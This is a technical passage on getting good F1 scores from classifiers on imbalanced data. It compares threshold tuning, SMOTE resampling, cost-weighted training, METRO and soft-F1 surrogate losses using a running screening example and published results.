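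If the metric changes later, only steps 3 and 4 need repeating. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, point out that a model trained on cross-entropy can be used with any ratio of error costs, since the costs affect only the threshold.

### All-negative predictions from the default threshold

Suppose training on the screening data has worked perfectly, and the model scores each group at its η, which is 0.005 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.375 for C. At the default threshold of 0.5, it still flags nobody, as it would if training had collapsed.

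Step 3 solves this without changing any weights. Any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.375, including F\*/2 = 0.1875, flags group C and gives an F1 of 0.375, the highest possible on this data. A developer who sees no positive predictions should look at the scores before retraining. If they differ between cases, the model may have learned something useful, and a threshold search will show how much. If every case has the same score, no threshold can do better than flagging everyone, which gives an F1 of 0.039.

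Koyejo and colleagues measured the effect of the default threshold of 0.5 on real data by training logistic regression models and comparing their F1 at that threshold with their F1 at a tuned one. For data with several classes, the table gives macro-F1.

| Data | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images of 6 types of scene | 0.395 | 0.689 |
| Handwritten letters, 26 classes | 0.483 | 0.574 |
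| Web pages, 1 class | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| News articles, 65 topics | 0.515 | 0.498 |

Tuning lowered the average F1 on the news articles, where some topics had very few positive articles. For topics with at least 50 positive articles in both the training and the test data, tuning raised F1 from 0.843 to 0.851.

### From good probabilities to good predictions

Real models only approximate η. How much accuracy this costs depends on the excess cross-entropy E, which is the model's expected cross-entropy minus the lowest possible value. For a single case with score s, the excess is

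η log(η/s) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − s)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if s = η and positive otherwise. Kotłowski and Dembczyński use it to bound the loss in accuracy:

1. The excess for a case is at least 2(s − η)², so a low excess means that the score is close to η.
2. At a threshold of 1/2, the model makes a worse decision than the best rule only if s and η are on opposite sides of 1/2. The distance from η to 1/2 is then at most |s − η|. The decision lowers expected accuracy by |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|s − η|.
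3. The mean of |s − η| over all cases is at most the square root of the mean of (s − η)², and hence at most √(E/2). Doubling this gives √(2E).

The error rate is therefore at most √(2E) above the lowest possible error rate. Many errors in the scores don't change the error rate. If the model gave group B a score of 0.30 instead of 0.10, its cross-entropy would rise, but its predictions at a threshold of 1/2 would stay the same.

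Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, prove a version of this bound for a limited class of models, such as neural networks of a given design. It compares the model with the best one in its class instead of the best possible one. The bound has the simple form √(2E) only if the "minimizability gap" is zero. This gap is the lowest loss that one model in the class can achieve over all cases, minus the loss from picking the best model in the class separately for each case. It is zero if some model in the class outputs η for every case. A positive gap is added to E under the square root, so low cross-entropy guarantees less.

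For F1, Kotłowski and Dembczyński obtain a bound of √(2E)/π if the developer uses the best threshold for the model. At a prevalence of 2%, this is 50 times the bound for accuracy. To guarantee a result within 0.1 of the best, E must be at most 0.005 for accuracy and 0.000002 for F1. The model that gives every screening case a score of 0.02 has an E of about 0.03, so its F1 bound is above 12, which is useless because F1 never exceeds 1. The bound proves that F1 approaches its optimum as cross-entropy approaches its minimum, but for rare classes it can't show that a particular model is good enough.

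### Consistency

A training method is consistent for a metric if the metric's value for the trained classifier converges to the best possible value as the amount of data grows. In 2014, two papers proved that estimating η on one part of the data and choosing the threshold on another is consistent. Koyejo and colleagues cover metrics that are ratios of weighted sums of the four confusion-matrix counts, such as accuracy and F1. Their main condition is that the estimates converge to η.

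*On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, by Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal, covers continuous functions of recall, specificity and prevalence when the best rule is a threshold on η. It also assumes that no sizeable group of cases has η exactly at the best threshold, because tiny errors in the scores could move such a group from one side to the other. The screening example meets this condition for F1 because 0.1875 lies between the values for groups B and C. Kotłowski and Dembczyński do not need this condition, and they show that choosing the threshold on n cases instead of the whole population lowers performance by at most an amount proportional to √(log n / n).

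In simulations by Narasimhan and colleagues, the F1 of logistic regression with a tuned threshold approached the optimum as the training set grew. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a gap remained in most of their tests. Training a linear classifier on the metric itself, as SVMperf does, did not guarantee a better result. At a prevalence of 10%, it also left a gap, even though the best classifier in these simulations was linear.

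These results assume that the model can represent η. Mao and colleagues (2025) object that this assumption makes the results less relevant to the restricted models that developers use in practice.

### Two meanings of the best F1

Ye and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called maximizing F1. The first is to find a fixed rule that labels each case separately and has the highest F1 on a very large test set. The second is to choose all the labels for a particular test set together so that their expected F1 is as high as possible.

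The two goals can require different predictions. Suppose half of all patients are certain to be positive and the other half have η = 0.45.

| | Flag only the certain patients | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in the whole population | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| Expected F1 for a test set with one patient of each kind | 0.850 | 0.817 |

In the test set of two, flagging only the patient who is certain to be positive gives an F1 of 1 if the other patient is negative and 2/3 if the other is positive. The average is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.85. Flagging both gives 2/3 if the other patient is negative and 1 if the other is positive, for an average of 0.817. Ye and colleagues prove that the best F1 under the two goals becomes practically the same for large test sets.

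When n cases are labelled together and their true labels are independent given the features, the best labelling always flags the k cases with the highest η, for some k. This leaves n + 1 candidate labellings instead of 2ⁿ. Ye and colleagues found an algorithm that handles tens of thousands of cases within seconds, while earlier ones took hours.

In their experiments, when the model was wrong, rules fitted to maximize F1 on labelled data, including tuned thresholds, did better than using the model's probabilities to optimize F1 on the test set. This makes sense because a threshold search checks the scores against labels, whereas the test-set method assumes the probabilities are correct. Given a good model, the test-set method did better with rare classes in small datasets and when the mix of cases changed.

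### Too few cases to choose a threshold

The threshold that performs best on a small dataset may have done so by chance. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it. They consider a model whose scores are pure noise. The optimal choice is then to flag everyone, which gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of positives.

A threshold might flag only the case with the highest score, which is positive with probability π. If that case is positive and about πn of the others are too, F1 on the tuning data is 2/(2 + πn). This is higher than the F1 for flagging everyone if n is below (1 − π)/π², or 2,450 cases at a prevalence of 2%. Below this limit, more data doesn't reduce the probability that the worse threshold looks better.

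The probability is only 2% for a single flagged case, but other high thresholds can also score well by chance. Suppose the tuning set has 1,000 cases, 20 of them positive. Flagging everyone, the optimal rule, gives an F1 of 0.039. Flagging only the 30 highest-scored cases looks better, with an F1 of at least 0.040, if at least one of them is positive, which happens in about 46% of such tuning sets.

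Lipton and colleagues simulated this with a million tuning cases and prevalences from 50% down to one in a million. At high prevalences the selected threshold usually flagged nearly every case, and at very low ones it flagged almost none. Accuracy is much less vulnerable, because the probability of choosing a wrong threshold falls exponentially with the number of cases.

A shortage of positives may also explain a pattern that Musayev found with informative models. The study compares F1 at a tuned threshold with F1 at 0.5 across 45 yes-or-no tasks and four types of model.

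| Positives to negatives | Mean change in F1 from tuning |
|---|---|
| More than 1:5 | −0.009 |
| 1:5 to 1:15 | +0.045 |
| 1:15 to 1:40 | +0.120 |
| 1:40 to 1:100 | +0.100 |
| Less than 1:100 | +0.045 |

When positives are common, 0.5 is already close to the best threshold. Musayev suggests that the gain from tuning the threshold shrinks again below 1:100 because the tuning data contain too few positives to choose a stable threshold, but has not tested this directly.

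### Miscalibrated scores

Miscalibration need not harm this method, because Ye and colleagues prove that any score that ranks cases in the same order as η can reach the best F1 with a suitable threshold. Suppose an over-confident model gives the three screening groups scores of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.1875 would wrongly flag group B, but the developer could find a better one, between 0.60 and 0.90, by searching on labelled data. If the model ranks some patients from group B above those in group C, no threshold can fully correct the error. The calibration check in step 2 matters if the developer wants to compute the threshold from the F\*/2 rule, use the test-set method or show the scores to doctors as risks.

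Even a well-calibrated model can benefit from tuning its threshold. The perfectly calibrated screening model gains 0.375 in F1 from a better threshold. Musayev found almost no correlation between calibration error and the gain from tuning (r = −0.087). The neural networks had by far the largest calibration error but gained the least. The gain depends on how many cases have scores between 0.5 and the best threshold and how often those cases are positive, and average calibration error doesn't measure either of these.

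### Changes in prevalence

A threshold right for one population can be wrong for another. If another hospital takes over group C, as in the earlier example, the scores for groups A and B are still correct. But the old threshold of 0.1875 flags nobody, so F1 is 0, although flagging group B would give 0.173. The test-set method would adjust without new labels, because it uses the scores of the remaining patients.

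In an outbreak, the probabilities themselves change. Suppose prevalence rises from 2% to 20%, while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds η/(1 − η) are then multiplied by 12.25, the ratio of the new prevalence odds (0.25) to the old (0.0204). In group B, η rises from 0.10 to 0.58, and in group C from 0.375 to 0.88. The old model at its old threshold still flags only group C, for an F1 of 0.53, while flagging B and C would give 0.73. A developer who knows the new prevalence can adjust the odds of each score in the same way and choose a new threshold, again without retraining.

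### Tuning the threshold or resampling the data

When positives are rare, many developers change the training data instead. They remove negative cases, repeat positive ones or create artificial positives. The best-known method for creating artificial positives is SMOTE, which picks a positive case and one of its nearest positive neighbours and places a new case at a random point on the line between them.

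Resampling changes the prevalence that the model learns from. Balancing the screening data perfectly multiplies the odds by 49, and an ideal model then outputs 0.20, 0.84 and 0.97 for the three groups. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags B and C, so it is no longer all-negative. Flagging B and C is the best rule for balanced accuracy, but its F1 is only 0.258. The model separates the groups no better than before, and its scores now greatly overstate the risk.

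The largest recent comparison, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), fits this account. It tested SMOTE on 106 datasets with six types of model, giving 636 dataset-model pairs.

| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean (geometric mean of recall and specificity) | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC (chance that a positive case outranks a negative one) | 49.7% |
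| PR-AUC (area under the curve of precision against recall) | 34.3% |

SMOTE helped most on G-mean and F1, which depend on the threshold. It raised ROC-AUC, which measures only the ranking of cases, in about half of the pairs, with a median gain of zero. PR-AUC fell more often than it rose. SMOTE also worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and label, in 470 of the 636 pairs. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on G-mean by a median of about 0.04.

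Musayev seems to find the opposite. Across the 45 tasks, tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and SMOTE followed by tuning raised it by 0.076. The results by model type show where the difference comes from.

| Model | Tuning alone | SMOTE and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

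Tuning alone was better for three of the four models, and the higher average for SMOTE comes entirely from the neural network. Both columns include tuning, so a better threshold can't explain that gain. SMOTE may have helped the network learn a better ranking from few positives. But the tasks are a weak basis for general claims, because 30 of the 45 are synthetic and the other 15 come from only three sources.

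Other evidence also suggests that resampling can improve the ranking for some models. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the mean ROC-AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark included no strong tree ensembles and no tuned thresholds. But when Intharah and colleagues tried SMOTE with TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tabular data, it worsened ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and the Brier score. They also report that *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026), a benchmark of more than 40 methods on 57 datasets, found no method that was best throughout.

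## Training with error weights that match the metric

Resampling changes how much each class counts in training. Multiplying each case's loss by a weight can have the same effect without changing the data. The weights can make a missed positive count more or less than a false positive. For F1 and other ratio metrics, the best achievable score determines the right weights.

### From a ratio to weighted errors

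F1 is a ratio A/B, where A = 2TP and B is the number of positive cases plus the number of flagged cases. A rule has an F1 above a number λ exactly when its A − λB is positive. When λ is the best F1, the largest possible value of A − λB is therefore zero, as in the derivation of the F1 threshold.

Unlike the ratio, A − λB is a sum over cases. Flagging a positive case adds 2 to A and 1 to B, which raises the sum by 2 − λ. Flagging a negative case adds 1 to B and leaves A unchanged, which lowers the sum by λ. Maximizing A − λB therefore means minimizing a weighted count of errors, in which a missed positive has weight 2 − λ and a false positive has weight λ.

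The developer doesn't know the best F1 in advance but can approach it in steps. Each step takes the F1 of the current rule as λ, finds the best rule for the resulting weights, and uses the F1 of that rule as the next λ. In optimization, this is known as Dinkelbach's method. In the screening example, starting from a rule that flags everyone, it takes three steps:

| λ | Cost of a missed positive | Cost of a false positive | Flag if η is at least | Flagged groups | New F1 |
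|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.039 | 1.961 | 0.039 | 0.020 | B and C | 0.258 |
| 0.258 | 1.742 | 0.258 | 0.129 | C | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | 1.625 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | C | 0.375 |

In the last step, A − λB is 150 − 0.375 × 400 = 0, so no rule can have a higher F1. F1 never falls from one step to the next, because a rule with a positive A − λB has an F1 above λ.

The steps also move away from the all-negative classifier. Its F1 is 0, so λ becomes 0 and false positives have zero weight. The best rule for these weights flags everyone, which is where the table starts. In this example, a λ above 0.75 would make the all-negative classifier optimal, but its F1 of 0 would then reset λ to 0.

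The final weights have a ratio of 4.3 to 1. Many developers instead weight the classes by inverse frequency, which here gives a ratio of 49 to 1. Like resampling to balance the classes, this leads the classifier to flag both B and C, which is best for balanced accuracy but not for F1. The denominator of accuracy is the total number of cases regardless of the predictions, so both types of error always have equal weight and there is no λ to find.

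For an ideal model, weighting the errors has the same effect as changing the threshold. Trained with weights of 1.625 and 0.375, the model would score the three groups at 0.02, 0.33 and 0.72, so the default threshold of 0.5 would flag only group C. Ordinary training followed by a threshold of 0.1875 gives the same predictions.

### Why weights can beat a threshold

Error weights can do better than a threshold only if the model can't output η for every case. A linear model, for example, computes a weighted sum of the features and flags cases whose sum exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold shifts the boundary between flagged and unflagged cases but can't rotate it, and the boundary with the best F1 may not be parallel to the one with the best accuracy. Mao and colleagues show a similar mismatch on simulated data with two features, where the best linear boundary for F0.5 is not parallel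 to that of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier.

A smaller example shows how the choice of features can go wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive and the model can use only one of two yes-or-no tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a "yes" | 500 | 40 |
| Truly positive cases among them | 100 | 30 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.250 | 0.273 |
| Best F1 at any threshold | 0.333 | 0.429 |
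| Lowest weighted error count at λ = 0.429 | 157 | 114 |

Minimizing cross-entropy selects test 1, which rules out half of the cases with certainty. With test 1, no threshold gives an F1 above 0.333. Minimizing the weighted errors selects test 2 and gives an F1 of 0.429.

But gradient descent can't minimize a count of errors, weighted or not, because its slope is zero. Developers instead minimize a surrogate that only approximates the weighted errors, usually weighted cross-entropy. With the same weights, the weighted cross-entropy per case is 0.227 for test 1 and 0.276 for test 2, so training would still select the wrong test even though the reduction to weighted errors is exact.

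### Searching over a grid of weights

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues prove the reduction for any dataset and any set of classifiers, however restricted. Their algorithm trains one classifier for each λ on a grid and keeps the one with the best F1 on held-out data. If the grid contains the right λ and the classifier trained with it has a weighted error rate within ε of the minimum, that classifier's F1 is within ε/π of the best, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, a weighted error rate 0.002 above the minimum can lower F1 by up to 0.1.

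They acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't generally hold for surrogates. They therefore also tried weights outside the range that the theory allows and tuned a threshold after weighted training, although the theory calls for no such threshold. For logistic regression on four datasets with several labels per case, they report these macro-F1 scores, in percent:

| Data | Neither | Threshold only | Weights only | Both |
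|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 101 topics | 40.9 | 52.9 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Photographs, 6 types of scene | 67.0 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Aviation safety reports, 22 labels | 44.7 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Yeast genes, 14 functions | 38.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

Once the threshold is tuned, adding weights changes the score by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. For SVMs, the gain is at most 1.0 point. Weights without a tuned threshold score much lower on the news articles, where the rarest topic applies to only 0.008% of articles. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues recommend combining weights with a threshold, but nearly all of the gain on these datasets comes from the threshold.

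Error weights and a tuned threshold both mattered on an artificial dataset in which about 2% of cases are positive and no straight line separates the classes well. A cost-weighted SVM reached an F1 of 58.0% without a tuned threshold. With one, it reached 67.5%, which is the optimum. Logistic regression never got above 56.5%, with or without weights.

Weights also can't replace every kind of requirement. In an example adapted from the same paper, three groups contain 65%, 30% and 5% of cases, with η at 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15. False positives may not exceed 10% of all cases, and the rule must flag all of a group or none of it. Flagging either of the larger groups would break the limit, so the best permitted rule flags only the smallest group, where positives are least likely. No pair of weights produces this rule, because minimising weighted error always flags the groups with higher η first.

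### METRO

Mao and colleagues built METRO, short for "metric optimization", on the same reduction. One version finds λ by binary search. If the largest possible A − λB is positive, λ is too low, and if it is negative, λ is too high. In the screening example, the search starts at λ = 0.5, where the largest value is −50, then moves to 0.25, where it is +50, and then to 0.375, where it is zero.

On real data, each of these steps requires training a model, and the largest A − λB can only be estimated, so the search stops when the estimate is within a margin of error, ε, of zero. Because this margin is hard to calculate, the second version tries evenly spaced values of λ and selects one by cross-validation. Trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 takes about 100 training runs, compared with about seven for the binary search.

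The guarantee is relative to the best model of the same type, such as the best linear model, and holds for a finite amount of data. With high probability, METRO's F1 falls short of that model's by at most 4ε/π with the binary search and 2ε/π with the grid. With the logistic loss, halving ε takes roughly 16 times as much data. ε also includes the minimizability gap described earlier, which more data doesn't reduce. This gap is zero if the model can output η for every case, but then thresholding is optimal too. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the restricted models that give METRO its advantage.

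Mao and colleagues tested the grid version on pairs of classes from three image datasets, using a small neural network. They report these F1 scores, averaged over five runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Tuned threshold | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Tuned weights | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Tuned weights and threshold | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
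| METRO | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.971 |

METRO scores highest on all three datasets. The lead is clear on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test METRO on more imbalanced data, where developers most need help with F1.

It is also unclear whether the error weights explain the gain. At an F1 of 0.936, a missed positive has a weight of 1.064 and a false positive 0.936, so the two are almost equal. Unlike ordinary weighted cross-entropy, METRO's loss also assigns weights to correct predictions, and it adds a constant to keep all the weights from being negative. With the paper's suggested constant, the loss for a positive case is lowest at a score of 0.69 instead of 1, and the loss for a negative case at 0.34 instead of 0. Softening the targets like this resembles label smoothing, a common technique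 that can improve a neural network on its own. The comparison with tuned weights doesn't separate the effect of the softer targets from that of the error weights.

### An error in METRO's Jaccard formula

METRO's results for the Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN), can't be right as printed. The index equals F1/(2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.900 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.82, but the paper gives 0.469 for ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

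The discrepancy comes from the paper's formula. Its denominator has the coefficients (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, 3/4), so it includes true positives, false negatives and true negatives but no false positives, and the score is TP/(TP + FN + TN). The coefficients for the Jaccard index would be (−1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4). The printed results fit the wrong formula, which gives 0.45/0.95, or 0.47, if the classes are equally large and the classifier gets 10% of each wrong.

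A classifier that flags every case gets a perfect 1 on this score, because false positives shrink the denominator. METRO has the highest score on CIFAR-10, 0.658. If the experiments used the printed formula, a classifier could reach that score only by flagging at least 48% of the negative cases. Its true Jaccard index would be at most 0.68, well below the 0.82 of ordinary training. METRO's higher score would then mean that it had moved further towards the useless classifier that flags every case. The coefficients for F1 are correct, so this error doesn't affect the F1 results.

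### Updating the weights during training

Training a large network once for every λ takes a lot of compute. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends METRO to multi-label problems and adjusts λ within a single training run. After each batch, the new λ is, for example, 70% of the old λ plus 30% of the metric's value on that batch. In the paper's tests, an epoch took about as long as with ordinary cross-entropy.

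They compared this method, called MMO, with a tuned threshold on photographs (MS-COCO) and news articles (Reuters-21578). They trained the whole network in one set of tests, and only a linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network in another.

| Micro-F1 | Tuned threshold | MMO |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, whole network | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| Photographs, linear layer only | 0.643 | 0.668 |
| News articles, whole network | 0.852 | 0.863 |
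| News articles, linear layer only | 0.755 | 0.778 |

The advantage over thresholding is larger when the model is more restricted, as the theory predicts. With the whole network, the gain on photographs is about the size of the standard deviation between runs.

These datasets are sparse, meaning that most labels don't apply to most cases, so they partly provide the test that METRO lacked. But micro-F1 pools all labels, so even a small batch contains many positives. For a single rare class, the F1 of a batch is a poor guide to λ, because many batches contain no positives. If the program records an F1 of 0 for those batches, λ ends up too low and the model flags too many cases.

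### Weighting during training or adjusting afterwards

The strongest evidence against weighted training comes from a study by four economists. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, consider tasks in which one error is much worse than another, such as missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray. They gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and compared two ways of using the weights:

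1. Train on weighted cross-entropy.
2. Train on ordinary cross-entropy, then multiply each class's predicted probability by its weight and rescale the results to add up to 1. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.10 into 9.9/(9.9 + 0.9), or 0.92.

One image network was trained on about 64,000 chest X-rays, each with at most one diagnosis, and another on the CIFAR images. The table shows the weighted cross-entropy on test data, averaged over five runs, with lower values being better.

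| Class with the high weight | Weighted in training | Adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every task, even though the weighted model had trained on that loss. In every task except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment beat the best run of weighted training. The final decisions differed less. On a weighted score for correct decisions, where higher is better, adjustment raised the result for pneumonia from 0.292 to 0.309 but made no difference for enlarged heart or infiltration.

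Autor and colleagues explain this by separating a loss function's effect on what the model learns about a case from its effect on what the model then predicts. Heavy weights push the predictions in the right direction, but they also flatten the loss over much of its range. With weights of 99 to 1, the best output is 0.92 for a case with a probability of 0.10 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.50. Learning to tell these cases apart hardly lowers the loss, so the gradient for learning it is weak.

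This explanation is less convincing for pneumonia, which makes up only 0.3% of the training images. Most probabilities are then very low, but the best output still rises from 0 to 0.84 as the probability rises from 0 to 0.05. Autor and colleagues note that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Noise is another possible cause, since the weights make training depend heavily on about 200 pneumonia images. Autor and colleagues doubt a purely statistical explanation because weighted training beat unadjusted ordinary training. But unadjusted training ignores the weights, so it would do badly on the weighted loss even if it had learned more.

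The study doesn't test F1, and its weights are far more extreme than the 4.3 to 1 that maximizes F1 in the screening example. Its main tasks also have many classes. In earlier work on pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, three of the four economists found effects that were statistically significant but small. For a binary classifier, the study is a reason to try adjusting the predictions first, but it doesn't show that moderate weights do harm. Weighting is still better than training without weights and not adjusting the predictions.

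### Weights in large networks

The weights may also have little lasting effect in large networks. Byrd and Lipton found in a 2019 study that the effect of weights fades during training if the network is large enough to separate the training cases perfectly (cited in Kang and Mussmann, 2026, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*). Such a network can bring the loss on every training case close to zero. The weighted loss is then small whatever the weights are, so they no longer determine which errors the network makes on new cases.

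Kang and Mussmann weighted each case, for example by how strongly human annotators agreed about its label. They tried weighting the loss, sampling high-weight cases more often, training only on those cases, and predicting the weights directly. None of these methods consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, even when the evaluation used the same weights.

The size of the dataset can also change the best weight. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies networks in which only the last layer is retrained, with more parameters than the data can determine. In one experiment, 91% of the images show trucks and 9% show airplanes. The usual choice is to weight the classes by the ratio of these shares, but the best weight also depended on the number of retraining images. A developer who derives the weights from F1 should therefore treat them as a starting point and check nearby values on held-out data.

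## Replacing the metric with a smooth formula

Minimising weighted cross-entropy can produce the wrong model even with the right error weights. A more direct method keeps the metric's formula and replaces only the step function that turns a score into a yes-or-no prediction, because gradient descent can't handle it. The replacement is a curve that rises gradually, so a small change in a score also changes the metric.

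### Soft counts

The construction has five steps:

1. The model gives each case a score s between 0 and 1.
2. A smooth step turns s into a soft prediction ŷ, also between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is ŷ = s.
3. Each positive case adds ŷ to TP and 1 − ŷ to FN. Each negative case adds ŷ to FP and 1 − ŷ to TN. The totals are called soft counts.
4. The metric's usual formula, applied to the soft counts, gives the soft metric.
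5. Gradient descent minimises one minus the soft metric.

For F1, let T = Σyŷ be the soft number of true positives, and let S = Σ(y + ŷ) be the number of positive cases plus the soft number of flagged cases. Soft F1 is then 2T/S. In medical imaging, where F1 is called Dice, it is called soft Dice. Lee, Yang and Yoo (2021), in *A Surrogate Loss Function for Optimization of Fβ Score in Binary Classification*, trace this kind of loss to a 2013 paper by Pastor-Pellicer and colleagues.

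For example, a batch of four cases might have labels 1, 0, 0, 0 and scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. If ŷ = s, then T = 0.6, S = 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and soft F1 is 1.2/2.2 = 0.545. The ordinary F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is 1, because the classifier flags only the positive case.

Soft counts are the expected counts of a classifier that flags each case at random with probability ŷ. Soft accuracy therefore equals that classifier's expected accuracy, but soft F1 doesn't equal its expected F1, because F1 is a ratio of counts. The random classifier's expected F1 on this batch is 0.491.

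### The gradient of soft F1

Raising one soft prediction by a small amount adds that amount to S, and also to T if the case is positive. By the quotient rule, the slope of soft F1 with respect to that prediction is

2(yS − T)/S².

In the batch, the slope is 2(2.2 − 0.6)/4.84 = +0.66 for the positive case and −1.2/4.84 = −0.25 for each negative case. Gradient descent raises the positive score and lowers the others. The slope is the same for all three negatives, even though one scores 0.3 and another 0.1.

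Multiplying these numbers by s(1 − s), as with squared error, gives slopes of +0.16, −0.05, −0.04 and −0.02 with respect to the model's unbounded output z. A missed positive with a score near 0 therefore has almost no slope.

For a group of cases with conditional probability η, the average slope is 2(ηS − T)/S². It is positive when η is above T/S, which is half the current soft F1. This is the F\*/2 rule with the current soft F1 in place of F\*. Suppose every screening case starts with a score of 0.02. Soft F1 is then 8/400 = 0.02, so training raises the scores of groups B and C, whose η is above 0.01, and lowers those of group A. Once soft F1 passes 0.20, half of it is above 0.10, and training starts to lower group B's scores too.

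The slope within a group keeps its sign until scores in the rest of the dataset change, so the group's scores keep moving towards 0 or 1. Under cross-entropy, they would settle at η. In the screening example, soft F1 is highest, at 0.375, when the score is 1 for group C and 0 for groups A and B.

The slope of soft accuracy with respect to a case's score averages 2η − 1, where η is the probability that the case is positive. Training therefore raises scores where η is above 1/2 and lowers them where it is below. In the screening example, it lowers every score to 0. Smoothing makes accuracy trainable, but labeling every case negative is still optimal in that example.

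In a batch without positive cases, T is 0 and y is 0 for every case, so every slope is zero and the model learns nothing. Larger batches make this rare. At a prevalence of 2%, only 0.6% of batches of 256 cases contain no positives. Bénédict, Koops and colleagues (2021) use batches of 256 in *sigmoidF1* partly for this reason, and say that ideally each batch would contain all the training data.

### How steep to make the step

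Using the score s directly gives a soft F1 that can be far from the real F1. A steeper function of the score, such as the sigmoid ŷ = 1/(1 + e^(−k(s − t))), reduces the gap. Here t is the threshold and k sets the steepness. A larger k brings the sigmoid closer to the true step but leaves more of it nearly flat.

Tsoi and colleagues point out this problem and propose a step made of three straight lines instead. The middle line is steep and passes through 0.5 at the threshold. The outer lines have a gentle slope, set by a parameter δ, and reach exactly 0 and 1 at the ends. For a threshold of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, ŷ rises from 0 to 0.1 as s goes from 0 to 0.25, from 0.1 to 0.9 as s goes from 0.25 to 0.75, and from 0.9 to 1 as s goes from 0.75 to 1.

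The table compares these choices on the batch of four, whose true F1 is 1. Each slope is the derivative of ŷ with respect to s.

| Smooth step | Soft F1 | Slope at s = 0.5 | Slope at s = 0.3 | Slope at s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score used directly | 0.545 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, k = 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sigmoid, k = 10 | 0.763 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid, k = 73 | 0.9997 | 18 | 0.00003 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
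| Three lines, δ = 0.1 | 0.673 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

At k = 73, soft F1 nearly equals the true F1, but a positive case with a score of 0.02 has almost no influence on training. At k = 1, every case has a slope, but the curve is so shallow that even a score of 0 counts as 0.38 of a positive prediction. The three-line step avoids both extremes but fits less closely.

The sigmoid has another problem when the threshold is near 0 or 1. With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.1, a score of 0 gives ŷ = 0.27. The three-line step gives ŷ = 0 for a score of 0 at every threshold, because its middle section narrows as the threshold approaches 0 or 1.

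Tsoi and colleagues also prove that the slope of their soft counts never exceeds a fixed limit, so a small change in the scores can't make the loss jump. This limit helps keep training stable, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches a good classifier, because a smooth loss can still be flat where the model starts.

### Different designs

#### sigmoidF1

Bénédict and colleagues designed sigmoidF1 for cases with several labels, such as film posters with several genres. They add an offset to the unbounded output z before applying the sigmoid, which moves the centre of the step. They choose the steepness (from 1 to 30) and the offset (from 0 to 2) by grid search. With an offset of 1, the step is centred on z = −1, which corresponds to a score of 0.27. A case with a score of 0.4 then counts as mostly positive during training but as negative at the default threshold of 0.5, so the developer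 has to account for the offset when choosing the final threshold.

Bénédict and colleagues compare this with a version that puts z directly into the formula. That version was unstable because z has no limits. If a batch has one positive case with z = 0.6 and three negative cases whose outputs sum to −1.55, then S is 0.05 and the "F1" is 24. The model can therefore raise the score without making better predictions.

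#### AnyLoss

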